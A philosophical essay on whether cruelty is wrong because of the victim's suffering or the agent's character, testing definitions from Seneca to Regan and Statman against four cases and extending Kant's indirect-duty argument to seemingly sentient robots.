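# Does Wrongful Cruelty Require Actual Suffering, and Does It Matter If the Victim Was Made?

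## What cruelty is, and four cases that test it

Cruelty ordinarily means causing or allowing suffering because one enjoys it or does not care about it. Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong. Some point to the victim's pain and some to the cruel person's state of mind. Others hold that the victim has a claim against such treatment whether or not it feels anything. Usually all three are present. A man who tortures a prisoner for pleasure causes pain, shows a vicious mind and violates the prisoner's claim against him. The disagreement matters when one of these is missing, as when someone acts out a torture on an object that feels nothing, or causes terrible pain while sincerely believing that he causes none.

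A second question is whether it matters that somebody designed the victim. Breeders already select dogs for temperament. In a story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, an inventor builds a toy kingdom, complete with subjects, and gives it to a tyrant to rule. If the subjects can suffer, it is not obvious what difference it makes that someone built them for this purpose. It is also not obvious that the tyrant does anything wrong if they can't suffer.

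Four terms come up throughout the debate. *Suffering* is felt experience that is bad for the one who has it, including fear and distress as well as pain. Clark's *The Pretext of "Necessary Suffering"* says that to be distressed by something is to find it an evil. *Sentience* is the capacity for felt experiences that are good or bad for the one who has them. Warren's *Difficulties with the Strong Animal Rights Position* counts pleasure, satisfaction, pain and frustration among these experiences. A being has *moral status* if it counts morally for its own sake and not only for the sake of others. A family photograph matters because people care about it, whereas a dog, on most views, would matter even if nobody did. To *wrong someone* is to violate a particular being's claim, which is different from merely acting badly. A man who drives home drunk and luckily meets nobody on the road has acted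 badly, but it is hard to name anyone he has wronged.

### The main definitions

Barrozo (2015), in *Cruelty in Criminal Law*, traces the earliest surviving sustained discussion of cruelty that he knows of to the Roman philosopher Seneca. Seneca wrote *Of Clemency* for the emperor Nero, who had the power to execute people, and he treated cruelty as a fault in punishing. The cruel man has a reason to punish but punishes without moderation. Seneca's example is the tyrant Phalaris, who tortured criminals rather than innocent people, but did so with incredible barbarity. Other people kill strangers for the sake of killing, and pirates flog their captives and burn them alive. Seneca admits that this looks like cruelty, but he calls it ferocity or madness instead because it avenges no offence. This is strange to a modern reader, since pleasure in torture is now the standard example of cruelty.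 Seneca may have found it strange too, because he goes on to offer a looser definition (a tendency of the mind towards harsh measures) to avoid hairsplitting.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, kept Seneca's account of cruelty as hardness of heart in exacting punishment (*Summa Theologiae*, New Advent's *Question 159. Cruelty*). Someone who tortures only for pleasure, regardless of any fault in the victim, shows savagery or brutality, which Aquinas classes as bestial rather than human wickedness. Delight therefore makes a case savagery instead of cruelty, though Barrozo reads Aquinas as making delight a requirement of cruelty. Aquinas also distinguishes the outward excess in a punishment, which he calls injustice, from cruelty, the inner hardness that makes a person ready to increase the punishment. On this account, a judge who passes too heavy a sentence because he has misread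 the statute would be unjust but not cruel.

Later writers mostly dropped the link with punishment. The political theorist Judith Shklar replaced it with unequal power. In *Putting Cruelty First* (1982), she defined cruelty as the wilful infliction of physical pain on a weaker being in order to cause anguish and fear. She later broadened the definition to include emotional pain and to allow the stronger party almost any aim. Her interest in the definition was political. Sin, in the religious sense, is an offence against God, but she described cruelty as "a wrong done entirely to another creature" and wanted to rank it as the worst vice without appealing to anything higher. In *Putting Public Cruelty First* (2026), Invernizzi argues that cruelty takes a specific political form, public cruelty, under institutions that hold the weak and the powerful in unequal positions.

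Philip Hallie, an American philosopher, went further and removed the state of mind from the definition altogether. The Kirkus review of his 1969 book, *The Paradox of Cruelty*, quotes him as saying that cruelty "is the infliction of ruin, whatever the motive". He had institutions in mind, above all the treatment of Black Americans from slavery onwards. In these cases, the victims' suffering is a by-product of something that society counts as good, and the people in charge want efficiency, not pleasure. The introduction to Hallie's *From Cruelty to Goodness* adds that such cruelty almost always attacks the victims' dignity and self-respect as well as their bodies. One could also speak of ruining a building, but Hallie elsewhere describes cruelty as the hurting of sentient beings, so his definition still requires someone to hurt, even without a cruel motive.

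The classification of cruelty that best fits ordinary usage comes from Tom Regan, a philosopher of animal rights, in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). *Sadistic* cruelty is enjoying another's suffering, and *brutal* cruelty is being unmoved by it when pity or mercy would be fitting. Each can be active or passive, depending on whether the person acts or fails to act, which gives four kinds. A torturer who enjoys his victim's suffering is actively sadistic, and a soldier who burns down an inhabited house and feels nothing is actively brutal. Someone who watches a stranger drown when he could easily throw a rope is passively sadistic if he enjoys it and passively brutal if he feels nothing.

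Statman (2022), in *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for Its Own Sake*, accepts only the sadistic kind of cruelty. He defines cruelty as a disposition to delight in the very infliction of suffering on others, and identifies it with the trait psychologists call everyday sadism. (Research described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain* suggests that people with this trait will hurt innocent others even when doing so disadvantages them.) His definition excludes brutal cruelty, so the soldier who feels nothing is not cruel, though he may be bad in many other ways. Statman also holds that a person can be cruel without properly understanding the moral standing of his victims. For example, a boy who delights in pulling the legs off a frog is cruel even if it has never occurred to him that frogs matter.

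All of these definitions require suffering, either in the act or as the object of the delight. Mayes's definition in *Naturalizing Cruelty* requires only the appearance of suffering. He wants a concept that biologists and neuroscientists can use, and he proposes that cruelty is a creature's disposition to be rewarded by the perception of injury. He leaves out indifference because it has too many unrelated causes. For example, he is far less troubled by millions of starving strangers than by his family's small troubles, and he sees no single mechanism there for a science of cruelty to explain. Because the reward comes from the perception, Mayes accepts that a false perception is enough. A man who enjoys hurting what he wrongly takes to be a living victim displays the same disposition as a man whose victim is real.

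### Four questions that people run together

These writers sometimes seem to disagree only because they are answering different questions: whether an act is cruel, whether a person is cruel, whether an act is wrong, and whether it wrongs anyone. The answers often agree, so it is easy to miss that they can differ.

Mayes follows the philosopher John Kekes in holding that cruelty belongs first to agents, and that a cruel act is the kind that a cruel agent would perform. On this view, a gentle person can do something cruel in a rage, and a cruel person can live blamelessly for fear of the police, so Statman concludes that actions are an unreliable guide to who is cruel. Hallie starts instead with what happens to the victims, and on his account a bureaucracy can be cruel even if nobody in it has a cruel character. The courts have never settled on one starting point. Barrozo sorts legal uses of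 the word by whether they look to the agent or the victim, and by whether they look for a state of mind or an objective standard. In *Louisiana ex rel. Francis v. Resweber* (1947), an accident had interrupted an execution, and the opinion that Barrozo quotes found no cruelty in a second attempt because nobody had meant to inflict unnecessary pain. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), by contrast, one of the opinions against the death penalty emphasized the severe mental pain that a punishment may cause even when nobody touches the prisoner's body.

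Cruelty and wrongness can each occur without the other. *Some Thoughts on Cruelty* (1980, republished on The Animals Voice website) gives the example of a dentist, who is not cruel merely because he causes pain. If he is clumsy and causes *unnecessary* pain, he is at fault but still not cruel. Likewise, an animal experimenter who takes no pleasure in the pain he causes may be doing something seriously wrong without being a sadist. Regan's doubts about relying on the charge of cruelty at all, which go back to his *Cruelty, Kindness, and Unnecessary Suffering* (1980), grow out of such cases. Conversely, a battlefield surgeon with no anaesthetic might perform a necessary amputation well and relish the screams. He does the right thing, but he is also cruel, at least if Statman is correct that calling someone cruel does not depend on judging the act wrong.

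People can agree that an act is wrong but disagree about whom it wrongs. One explanation of why it is wrong to torture a dog is that it upsets people who are fond of dogs. On that view, any claim the torturer violates belongs to a human being. Regan found this highly implausible. *Tom Regan, Case for Animal Rights* (2005), a set of lecture notes on his book, reports his view that torture wrongs the animals themselves.

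### The four cases

The following cases differ in who suffers, what the agent feels and what the agent believes.

| Case | Does anyone suffer? | What the agent feels | What the agent believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The torturer | Yes | Enjoyment of the victim's pain | That the victim is in pain |
| The farmer | Yes, needlessly | No malice and no pleasure in the pain | That the animals can feel pain, though he gives it little thought |
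| The man with the machine | No | Enjoyment of the pain he imagines as he beats it | That the machine, however lifelike, feels nothing |
| The vivisector | Yes | No pleasure in pain, and no pity | Sincerely, that animals feel nothing |

"Needlessly" in the farmer's case means that the suffering serves no purpose good enough to justify it, or that he could have achieved the purpose without it. The vivisector resembles some seventeenth-century followers of Descartes, who reportedly took the cries of the dogs they cut open for the noise of a mechanical spring.

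The torturer is cruel on every modern definition. Seneca would not have called him cruel, but thought him a madman. The definitions disagree about the farmer. Hallie would count what he does as cruel, since on his view motives are irrelevant and the animals are certainly hurt. Regan would call it brutal cruelty if the farmer is unmoved by suffering that ought to move him. For Statman, he is not cruel at all. He is also not cruel under Shklar's 1982 definition, because he does not set out to cause anguish and fear.

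The man with the machine does not commit a cruel *act* on Hallie's, Shklar's or Regan's account, because he hurts nobody. But Statman's definition concerns a disposition, and a man can be disposed to delight in inflicting suffering even when he inflicts none. The beating would then be evidence of that disposition, though perhaps weak evidence, given how little Statman trusts actions as a guide. Mayes does not require a real injury, but he does require that the agent take the injury to be real, and this man knows he is imagining it. Mayes distinguishes imagination and film from perception and leaves it to future brain research whether the concept should extend to them. So the man would satisfy Mayes's definition if the machine had fooled him, but it is unclear whether he does otherwise.

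The vivisector presents the reverse difficulty, since he causes plenty of suffering but takes no cruel enjoyment in it. He lacks pity, but one cannot pity suffering one believes is absent, and it seems wrong to call him indifferent to pain that he does not think exists. Statman's point about the boy and the frog does not help here, because the boy knows that the frog is in pain and fails to see that its pain matters, whereas the vivisector does not believe that the animal is in pain. Hallie's definition easily covers the vivisector. Regan's wording might cover him too, if it requires only a lack of fitting feeling towards an animal whose suffering one *in fact* causes.

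### Why a definition does not settle the moral question

The Animals Voice's *Causing Animal Pain, Taking Animal Life* argues that cruelty is logically possible only where suffering is possible, so nobody can be cruel to a machine, however furious the assault. If this is right about the word, then "cruel" is the wrong name for what the man does to his machine, but he may still be doing something wrong. Similarly, when Seneca refused to call the pirates cruel, he did not mean that they were free to go on burning their captives. The man's conduct may be bad because it expresses a vicious character, because it makes him more dangerous to others, or for some further reason. It may also be harmless. A neutral label for it is *victimless cruelty*, meaning conduct with the motives and outward form of cruelty towards something that feels nothing.

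A wider definition would not show that he did wrong either. Mayes deliberately removed the moral content from his concept, so being cruel in his sense only means having a certain kind of reward system. He suspects that the usual definitions appeal to us because we abhor cruelty and want the word to refer to something that is almost always wrong. If he is right, it is circular to argue that beating the machine is wrong because it is cruel, since we would have to decide whether it is wrong before we knew whether to call it cruel.

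Barrozo calls cruelty an "essentially contested concept", the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for a concept whose boundaries are permanently in dispute. That seems correct, and it is a reason not to wait for the dispute to end. Two people can agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about whether the vivisector is cruel, but the dog's pain is the same whoever is right. The questions that need an argument are whether the man's treatment of his machine is wrong even though nothing suffers, and whether the vivisector's treatment of the dog is wrong even though he lacks a cruel state of mind.

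## The view that cruelty is wrong because of the suffering it causes

The simplest answer to both questions is that it depends on whether anything suffers. The vivisector acts wrongly because the dog is in agony. The man with the machine does nothing wrong, at least to the machine, because it feels nothing. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Suffering is bad for whoever has it.
2. Because it is bad, everyone has a reason not to cause it, whoever the sufferer would be.
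3. Causing it without adequate justification is therefore wrong.

On this view, a cruel person's enjoyment or indifference may explain why he caused the suffering, but it isn't part of what makes the act wrong. Many people who hold the view are utilitarians, who believe that we should do whatever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. But one can accept the three steps without being a utilitarian, and some of the objections below apply only to utilitarians.

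The first step follows from the definition of suffering, so the substantive claim is that pain and fear normally fit that definition. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel points out that someone with a burn wants the pain to stop without having been taught to want this. Clark doubts the suggestion that animals have no sense of themselves, so that each pang is new to them and they never feel that they have been suffering for long. He replies that even if this were true, a pang is hard to bear.

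### Why one creature's pain gives others a reason

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, saw no reason why the law should let people torment animals. He argued that reason and speech can't determine which creatures deserve concern, because a grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby. He thought the capacity to suffer is what matters. Harrison, in *Do Animals Feel Pain?*, finds it curious that philosophers have treated Bentham's "Can they suffer?" as a rhetorical question. If cruelty is wrong because of the suffering it causes, we need to answer that question to judge whether treating a creature in a certain way is wrong.

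Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) gave the argument its best-known modern form. As Christine Korsgaard summarises it in *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, a creature that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and a creature that cannot suffer has no interests at all. So it is obvious why sentience matters. Anyone who thinks only rational beings count has to explain why the interests of other creatures don't count.

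Bentham and Singer ask people who already care about human suffering to be consistent. They have less to say to someone who doubts that anyone else's suffering gives him a reason to do anything. Nagel answers this person by describing a man in hospital with severe burns. The man understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, but asks how the pain of the patient groaning in the next bed could give him any reason to want that patient to have one. Nagel thinks the question is crazy, because the other patient's pain is just as awful and that gives the man a reason to want it relieved. On his view, pain is *agent-neutrally* bad (anyone has a reason to want it to stop) and not only *agent-relatively* bad (the sufferer alone has such a reason).

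Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that this doesn't follow. Everyone can agree that each man's pain is equally awful for the man who feels it. Nagel has to show that the awfulness is agent-neutral, and Carlson says he gives no reason to think so. Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) contains something like a reply. Nagel says that when a person feels pain, the thought that it is *his* plays no part in his sense that it is bad. He judges, "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it."

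This may be a correct description of pain, but it is weak evidence for the conclusion. Someone who looks out of the window and says "it's raining" isn't thinking about his town, even though it is raining only there. Likewise, a sufferer might think that his pain is bad without thinking about himself, even if it is bad only for him. Nagel concedes that he finds the claim self-evident and can support it with little that is more certain than the claim itself.

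Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, found a similar gap in an earlier argument by Nagel. She says in *The Sources of Normativity* that consistency can force a man to admit that his neighbour's desires give the neighbour reasons, but not to share those reasons. In her own argument, a man is tormenting a stranger, who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor realises that he would resent it and would think the other person obliged to stop. Since he would think this simply because he is a person, and his victim is a person too, he has to admit that he is obliged to stop. Korsgaard claims that this argument never really fails with anyone who listens to it, because nobody can hear words in a language he knows as mere noise. But dogs have no words, and some followers of Descartes did hear dogs' cries as mere noise.

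Korsgaard therefore needs a separate argument for animals. Kant held that we owe our duties concerning animals only to human beings, because only a being who can take part in making moral laws can oblige anyone. Korsgaard (2005), in *Fellow Creatures*, replies that a law can protect those who had no part in making it, as laws against theft and murder protect foreigners who cannot vote. She argues that when people demand that others not torture them, they are partly defending their power to make their own choices, but they also object to what torture does to them as animals. If being a creature for whom things can go well or badly is enough to give a human being a claim on others, then it gives a dog one too. Sebo (2019), reviewing her later book of the same name, takes the conclusion to be that anyone who values anything at all must value all sentient beings as ends.

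This is close to Bentham's conclusion, but Korsgaard and the utilitarians disagree about why the dog's pain matters. Utilitarians usually say that the pain is intrinsically bad. Korsgaard says that it matters because it matters to the dog, and that it is the dog that counts for its own sake. She can therefore say that someone who tortures a dog wrongs the dog, whereas on the utilitarian view he makes the world worse by adding pain to it, and it is less clear that he has violated anyone's claim.

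Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that Korsgaard's argument escapes the difficulty she saw in Nagel's. In *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021), he distinguishes two ways in which everyone might recognise something as good. They might agree that it is good for anyone in a certain position, or they might see it as a shared good that everyone has reason to pursue. Korsgaard's argument needs the second kind of recognition, but a person can accept the first without accepting the second.

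The suffering view needs only a weaker claim than Nagel or Korsgaard tries to prove. Nagel wants to show that everyone has a reason to want every pain to stop. The second step is only that everyone has a reason not to *cause* suffering, which someone could accept while denying that he has any duty to relieve the pain of strangers. A person who rejects even this has to say that the victim's agony gives the torturer no reason to stop, though the torturer might have other reasons, such as fear of prison or concern for his own character. This position is consistent, and neither Nagel nor Korsgaard clearly refutes it, but hardly anyone holds it.

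### Regan's case against the charge of cruelty

If suffering is what makes cruelty wrong, then calling someone cruel is an indirect way of objecting to the suffering he causes. Regan also thought it was bad tactics. His short essay of July 1980, republished by The Animals Voice, asks the animal movement to stop relying on the charge of cruelty, or at most to use it occasionally. He takes cruelty in its clearest sense to mean enjoying causing unnecessary pain, so the clumsy dentist in his example is not cruel. To show that an animal experimenter is cruel, we would have to show that he enjoys the animals' pain. That would be a judgment of his character, but the movement wanted to object to what he does.

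An experimenter can also truthfully deny that he is cruel if he finds that he takes no pleasure in the animals' pain. Regan guessed that most researchers and factory farmers could do this. The denial leaves the animals no better off, and Regan blames the accusers for choosing a charge that was so easy to answer.

Regan came to think this definition of cruelty too narrow. In the notes to his article in *Philosophy* that year, he says that an earlier discussion of his had missed the brutal kind, which is indifference to the suffering one causes. On this wider definition, an experimenter who takes no pleasure in the pain may still be cruel, but not if he feels pity. A technician might hate her job and pity every rabbit she handles while carrying out the Draize test, in which testers drip a concentrated solution of a product such as toothpaste into one of a rabbit's eyes and record the swelling,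 ulceration and blindness. She is neither sadistic nor brutal, and the rabbit may still go blind. Regan's case for ending the test therefore does not depend on whether the testers are cruel.

He makes the same point about kindness. One of his examples, in the lecture notes *Tom Regan, Case for Animal Rights*, is a racist who is kind only to members of his own race. A person can have good feelings towards some people and still treat others terribly.

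Cruelty may still make an act more wrong, and the 1980 essay calls an experimenter who enjoys the pain a sort of moral monster. But it recommends talking about unnecessary pain and death rather than cruelty.

### What makes suffering unnecessary

Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to cause unnecessary suffering. This is easy to agree on because the word "unnecessary" leaves open what the suffering is for, how much suffering that purpose justifies, and what else the person could have done.

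A farmer may castrate piglets without pain relief. If his purpose is to produce pork, the pain is unnecessary, because he could have used an anaesthetic, but the same pain may well be necessary if his purpose is to produce pork at last year's price with no extra labour.

Clark objects that people tend to define necessity in terms of human activities they never question, so the principle rules out nothing except technical incompetence. If *any* purpose counts, it does not rule out even that, because a man determined to run his farm with as little care as possible can truthfully say that some suffering is necessary for running it that way. Clark concludes that the purpose must have some importance of its own, which excludes impressing a friend or satisfying a minor whim for food whose production involves enormous suffering.

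Clark then applies the principle to meat. His readers don't need to raise and kill animals for food, because they could eat plants. Even if they insist on meat, they don't need factory farms, which are necessary only for eating as much meat as people do now with no attention to the animals' welfare. Clark says this is a reason to change the habit. He thinks anyone who takes the principle seriously must at least become a vegetarian. The argument depends on his readers having other food, and he says he is not discussing Arctic peoples or castaways. It also depends on giving little weight to the pleasure of eating meat, which many of his opponents would refuse to do.

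Even if the purpose is important and no gentler method would achieve it, the suffering may still be too great to justify. Singer decides this by weighing the harm against the benefits. Korsgaard quotes him as accepting that an experiment on a brain-damaged human being would be right if it took one life and was the only way to save several. She disagrees, holding that nobody may sacrifice an animal's good merely to promote someone else's, so the benefits of a painful experiment never justify it. She also doubts that anyone can make Singer's calculation. Medical knowledge has accumulated since Roman times, and it is unclear whether the harm counted against a modern cure should include harm to the animals from whom the first anatomists learned how bodies work, or to those in failed experiments that taught researchers only what doesn't work.

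A court can't leave the word so open. Under section 4 of the *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, which applies in England and Wales, a person commits an offence if all of the following are true:

- His act, or his failure to act, causes an animal to suffer.
- He knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that it would or was likely to.
- The animal is a "protected" one, which in practice means a vertebrate in human hands. (Spark, in *Protecting Wild Animals from Unnecessary Suffering*, points out that wild animals have no general protection of this kind.)
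- The suffering is unnecessary.

The Act then lists considerations for deciding whether suffering was necessary, including whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced it, whether he had a legitimate purpose (such as benefiting the animal or protecting people or property), and whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose. The court also considers whether he behaved as a reasonably competent and humane person would have. According to the official explanatory notes, the court should weigh these considerations against one another. In the notes' example, a horse suffers during riot control, and a court may well find the suffering necessary to protect people. The section exempts killing an animal in an appropriate and humane manner, which is consistent with the law's focus on suffering.

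The notes describe the test of knowledge as objective, so the prosecution need not prove that the defendant actually knew. A man who shuts his dog in a hot car without thinking about the danger can be guilty. The prosecution also doesn't have to show that he enjoyed it, since the section doesn't mention pleasure or malice. This is roughly the shift that Regan wanted, away from the agent's state of mind.

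Clark would be less satisfied with another factor on the list, whether the conduct complied with the relevant regulations, licences and codes of practice. According to the notes, suffering that inevitably results from following these rules would not normally be an offence. A farmer who follows a code that permits cramped housing for pigs is therefore probably safe, and the court has little reason to ask whether anyone needs to house pigs that way. Compliance may be a sensible defence in criminal law, where people need to know in advance what they may do, but it doesn't settle whether the suffering was morally necessary.

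### Verdicts on the four cases

The torturer acts wrongly because of what his victim feels, and would act just as wrongly if he took no pleasure in it. The farmer also acts wrongly, since by hypothesis his animals suffer needlessly. If they suffer as much as the torturer's victim does, his lack of malice doesn't make what he does any less serious, and if he has thousands of animals it may be much worse. Many people find this hard to accept at first, but it is the part of the view Regan and Singer would most want to defend.

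On this view, it is not wrong in itself for the man to beat the machine. The first step does not apply, because the machine has no experiences that could be bad for it. If Regan is right that cruelty requires suffering, the man is not being cruel either. If beating the machine makes him more likely to beat his children, he has a reason to stop, but only for the children's sake.

On the suffering view, the vivisector is right about whether pain matters but mistaken about the facts. Regan's essay on animal pain, on The Animals Voice, quotes Nicholas Fontaine's description of vivisectors at Port Royal, who nailed dogs to boards by their paws to watch the blood circulate and laughed at anyone who felt sorry for them.

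An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it is wrong given how things are, and in the *evidence-relative* sense if it is wrong given what the agent had reason to believe. The vivisector's act is wrong in the fact-relative sense unless some purpose justifies the agony, whatever he believes. Whether it is also wrong in the evidence-relative sense depends on how good his reasons for those beliefs were. Voltaire thought they were very bad. He pointed out that the dissection itself revealed in the dog all the organs of feeling that the dissector had, and asked whether nature had put them there so that the dog might not feel. The 2006 Act applies a similar test with the phrase "ought reasonably to have known", although a separate statute covers licensed experiments today.

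### Whether the torturer's pleasure counts in his favour

Utilitarians hold that pleasure is good no matter who has it, so a torturer's pleasure seems to count in favour of the torture. Bentham accepted this in a footnote to his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, where he considers a man whose motive is malice or cruelty and says that "even this wretched pleasure, taken by itself, is good". He adds that it may be faint or short, and is bound to be *impure*, his term for a pleasure that pain is likely to follow. But he holds that until the bad consequences arrive, it is as good as any other pleasure of the same intensity.

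With one torturer and one victim, Bentham's method still condemns the torture. Suppose the victim's pain amounts to 100 units and the torturer's pleasure to 10, so the torture makes things worse by 90 units. It would have made them worse by 100 if the torturer had been bored, so on this method his enjoyment is an improvement. If ten spectators enjoy the torture as much as he does, the pleasure totals 110 units and exceeds the pain. A utilitarian can reply that crowds who watch torture become more violent, and that other people will be afraid of being next. This may well be true, but the pleasure of a large enough crowd would outweigh these effects as well.

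Some later utilitarians accepted Bentham's answer. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended it even for a deluded sadist who only imagines his victims. Others, such as the economist John Harsanyi, changed the theory. Harsanyi proposed excluding antisocial preferences like sadism and envy from the calculation. He reasoned that utilitarians care about other people's welfare out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another for fun.

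Harsanyi's proposal deals with the spectators, but it requires giving up the idea that pleasure is good no matter who has it, and it needs a test for which pleasures to exclude. Someone can enjoy winning at chess even though his win disappoints his opponent. The best test is probably whether the person takes pleasure in the other's pain itself. The chess player could enjoy his victory just as much if his opponent didn't mind losing, but the torturer would stop enjoying himself if he knew his victim felt nothing.

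In Korsgaard's theory, the torturer's pleasure doesn't count at all, because a person's good has a claim on others only so far as it is compatible with their good, and enjoying someone's agony isn't. She also questions whether it makes sense to add up pleasures or pains across different creatures, since no single creature experiences the total. That would block the argument about the crowd, but it also makes it harder to explain why torturing two dogs is worse than torturing one. She acknowledges that the issue is difficult.

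The problem therefore arises for utilitarianism, and the suffering view can avoid it. According to the three steps, suffering is bad and causing it needs a justification. They don't include the claim that pleasure is always good, or that enough of it would justify causing suffering. Regan denies that it would. In the essay on The Animals Voice, he says that someone's enjoyment of making animals suffer is the *opposite* of an adequate justification. But if he means that the enjoyment makes the act worse, he is adding to the view, because on the three steps alone, two torturers who cause the same pain do equally wrong.

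### Whether suffering is always a harm

Friedrich Nietzsche would have objected earlier in the argument. He despised the hope of abolishing suffering and thought that people owed their greatest achievements to the discipline of enduring it. He also thought highly of cruelty. On one interpretation, he valued it as an expression of power and thought that victims could gain from it too, by developing the strength to face terrible truths about existence. His most persuasive examples are of cruelty towards oneself, as when an artist denies himself easier satisfactions and puts the frustrated energy into his work.

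Defenders of the suffering view can accept much of this. Suffering can be bad in itself and still do a person good overall, as in painful physiotherapy. The third step allows for such cases because it applies only to suffering that lacks an adequate justification. It also matters who chooses the suffering. Korsgaard agrees that a rational being may choose to undergo pain for reasons of his own, and that others should respect the choice. The artist has made such a choice, unlike the torturer's victim. Some victims come out of torture stronger, but the torturer can't cite this in his defence if he neither intended it nor had any reason to expect it.

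A more radical Nietzschean might deny that the artist's ordeal is bad for him even in itself, because it is part of what he values in his life. That may be true of some ordeals. If so, they would not count as suffering by the definition given earlier, and the view would give no reason to object to them. There would then be less suffering in the world than pain, but this would not excuse a torturer whose victim is desperate for the pain to stop.

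The challenge is even weaker when the victims are animals. Korsgaard observes that an animal can't know that its suffering will do it some good, or when the suffering will end, and that this may make its pain worse than a human's. A dog can still benefit from a painful operation, which is why the 2006 Act counts benefiting the animal as a legitimate purpose, but the farmer's animals don't benefit from their suffering.

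## The view that cruelty is wrong because of the agent

The suffering view gives very little reason to condemn the man who beats his machine, because the machine feels no pain and he may never go on to hurt someone who can. Many people still feel that he is doing something wrong, and when they try to explain why, they talk about him rather than the machine.

Philosophers have developed this view in three ways. Immanuel Kant held that cruelty damages the character of the person who is cruel. Robert Sparrow holds that a cruel act is bad because of the character it reveals, even if the act doesn't change that character. G. E. Moore held that delight in suffering is bad in itself, much as pain is.

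Each account can explain why an ordinary sadist acts wrongly, but they disagree about when it would not be wrong for the man to beat the machine. On Kant's account, he would do nothing wrong if the beatings had no effect on him. On Sparrow's, that would make no difference, but it might help if he were an engineer testing whether the machine could withstand blows. On Moore's, it depends on whether he enjoys the pain he imagines.

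### What cruelty does to the cruel person

Kant thought that only a person can put anyone under an obligation. *Kant's Treatment of Animals* quotes his statement that "man has duties only to man" and concludes that he classed animals as things. But he did not infer that people may treat them however they like. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he objects to working animals beyond their strength, and to painful experiments that serve mere speculation when the experimenter could reach the same end without them. His argument against cruelty has four steps:

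1. Animals show pain in much the way that people do, and people naturally feel sympathy when they see it.
2. To be cruel to an animal, a person has to suppress this sympathy, which weakens it.
3. He needs the same sympathy in order to treat other people well.
4. He therefore has a duty to avoid being cruel to the animal, though he does not owe this duty to the animal.

The animal's pain comes in only at the first step, as the thing that arouses the sympathy.

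Kant also made the argument in his lectures on ethics, which survive in his students' notes. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, quotes a passage about a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. Kant says the man fails in no duty to the dog, because the dog cannot judge, but damages the humanity in himself that he ought to show to other people. Kant also recommends William Hogarth's prints *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751) as a lesson for children. DRZE's *Brutalisation Argument*, an article from a German bioethics centre, describes how Tom Nero, the character in the prints, starts by tormenting animals, becomes a murderer and is executed, after which anatomists crudely dissect his corpse.

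Hogarth's story suggests that cruelty to animals is wrong because it endangers other people, and in his lectures Kant describes the duty to avoid it as an indirect duty to humanity. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, however, he describes it as a duty to oneself. *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2004) calls that passage the only text on the ethics of animals that Kant himself authorised, which is a reason to prefer it to the students' notes of his lectures.

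The difference would matter to the last person on earth, an example Nozick (1974) mentions in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. If cruelty to animals is wrong only because it endangers other people, this person may do whatever he likes to the remaining animals. If he owes it to himself to keep his sympathy alive, he still shouldn't be cruel to them. But even this duty is a little strange, because Kant says sympathy is valuable for helping us deal with other people, and there are none left.

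### Nozick's objection and the reply from resemblance

Nozick, an American philosopher, imagines that you feel like snapping your fingers to some music, but know that by some strange causal connection this will make 10,000 contented cows die in great pain. He expects readers to think you shouldn't do it. He doubts, though, that such acts brutalise people and make them more likely to kill other people for pleasure, as some would say. If it really is all right to do anything at all to an animal, he asks, why would doing it make anyone more dangerous? Someone who enjoys hitting a baseball squarely is no more likely to hit a person's head, because he understands that people aren't baseballs. Someone equally clear about the difference between people and animals should be just as safe. Nozick also asks whether butchers commit more murders than other people who keep knives around.

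The cows are also awkward for Kant because the person who snaps his fingers never sees or hears them, so he has no cries to harden himself against. Just knowing that they are dying in pain might harden him, but presumably because he would be ignoring something he recognised as a reason to stop. Kant's argument was supposed to work without any such reason.

The usual reply to Nozick is that a baseball, unlike an animal, doesn't scream when it is hit. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) traces Kant's worry to the similar ways that people and animals behave when someone hurts them. Flattery develops this into an answer, arguing that people's moral reactions depend mainly on how a creature looks and behaves, and much less on what they believe about it. His evidence includes workshops in which Kate Darling, who studies how people respond to robots, gave groups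 toy robot dinosaurs. After playing with the dinosaurs for about forty-five minutes, every participant refused to destroy one, though none believed it could feel anything. If people react this way while knowing that they are dealing with a toy, then keeping a clear line in mind may not stop those reactions from weakening.

This answers the baseball example, but Nozick could still point to people who have lost the reaction and are no danger to others. A surgeon gets used to cutting into living flesh without becoming more willing to hurt people outside surgery. She seems to have learned not to flinch in the operating theatre, rather than in general. Nozick concedes that whether someone who torments animals learns not to flinch only with animals or in general is a question about psychology, and the evidence so far is mixed.

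Even if cruelty does spread from animals to people, it is odd for Kant to rely on resemblance. A dog's cry resembles a child's because both are in pain. Kant has to say that pity for the child responds to someone who matters, while pity for the dog is a kind of mistake that people should keep making because it is useful. This is consistent, but few people who have pitied an injured dog would describe their pity that way.

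### The same argument for machines

A machine that behaved like a person in pain should serve Kant's argument just as well as a dog does. Flattery sets out the version that several writers on robots had already suggested:

1. If people regularly mistreat robots that seem sentient, they become more likely to mistreat human beings.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to mistreat human beings.
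3. So people ought to avoid mistreating robots that seem sentient.

Flattery thinks this might justify laws to protect such robots, even from their owners. An obvious objection is that robots, unlike animals, don't suffer. He replies that Kant's conclusion never depended on suffering, so its absence doesn't affect the argument. Others object that the argument gives the robots no real claim to anything and protects them only for the sake of people. He replies that the argument assumes robots have no moral status, so we shouldn't expect it to give them any.

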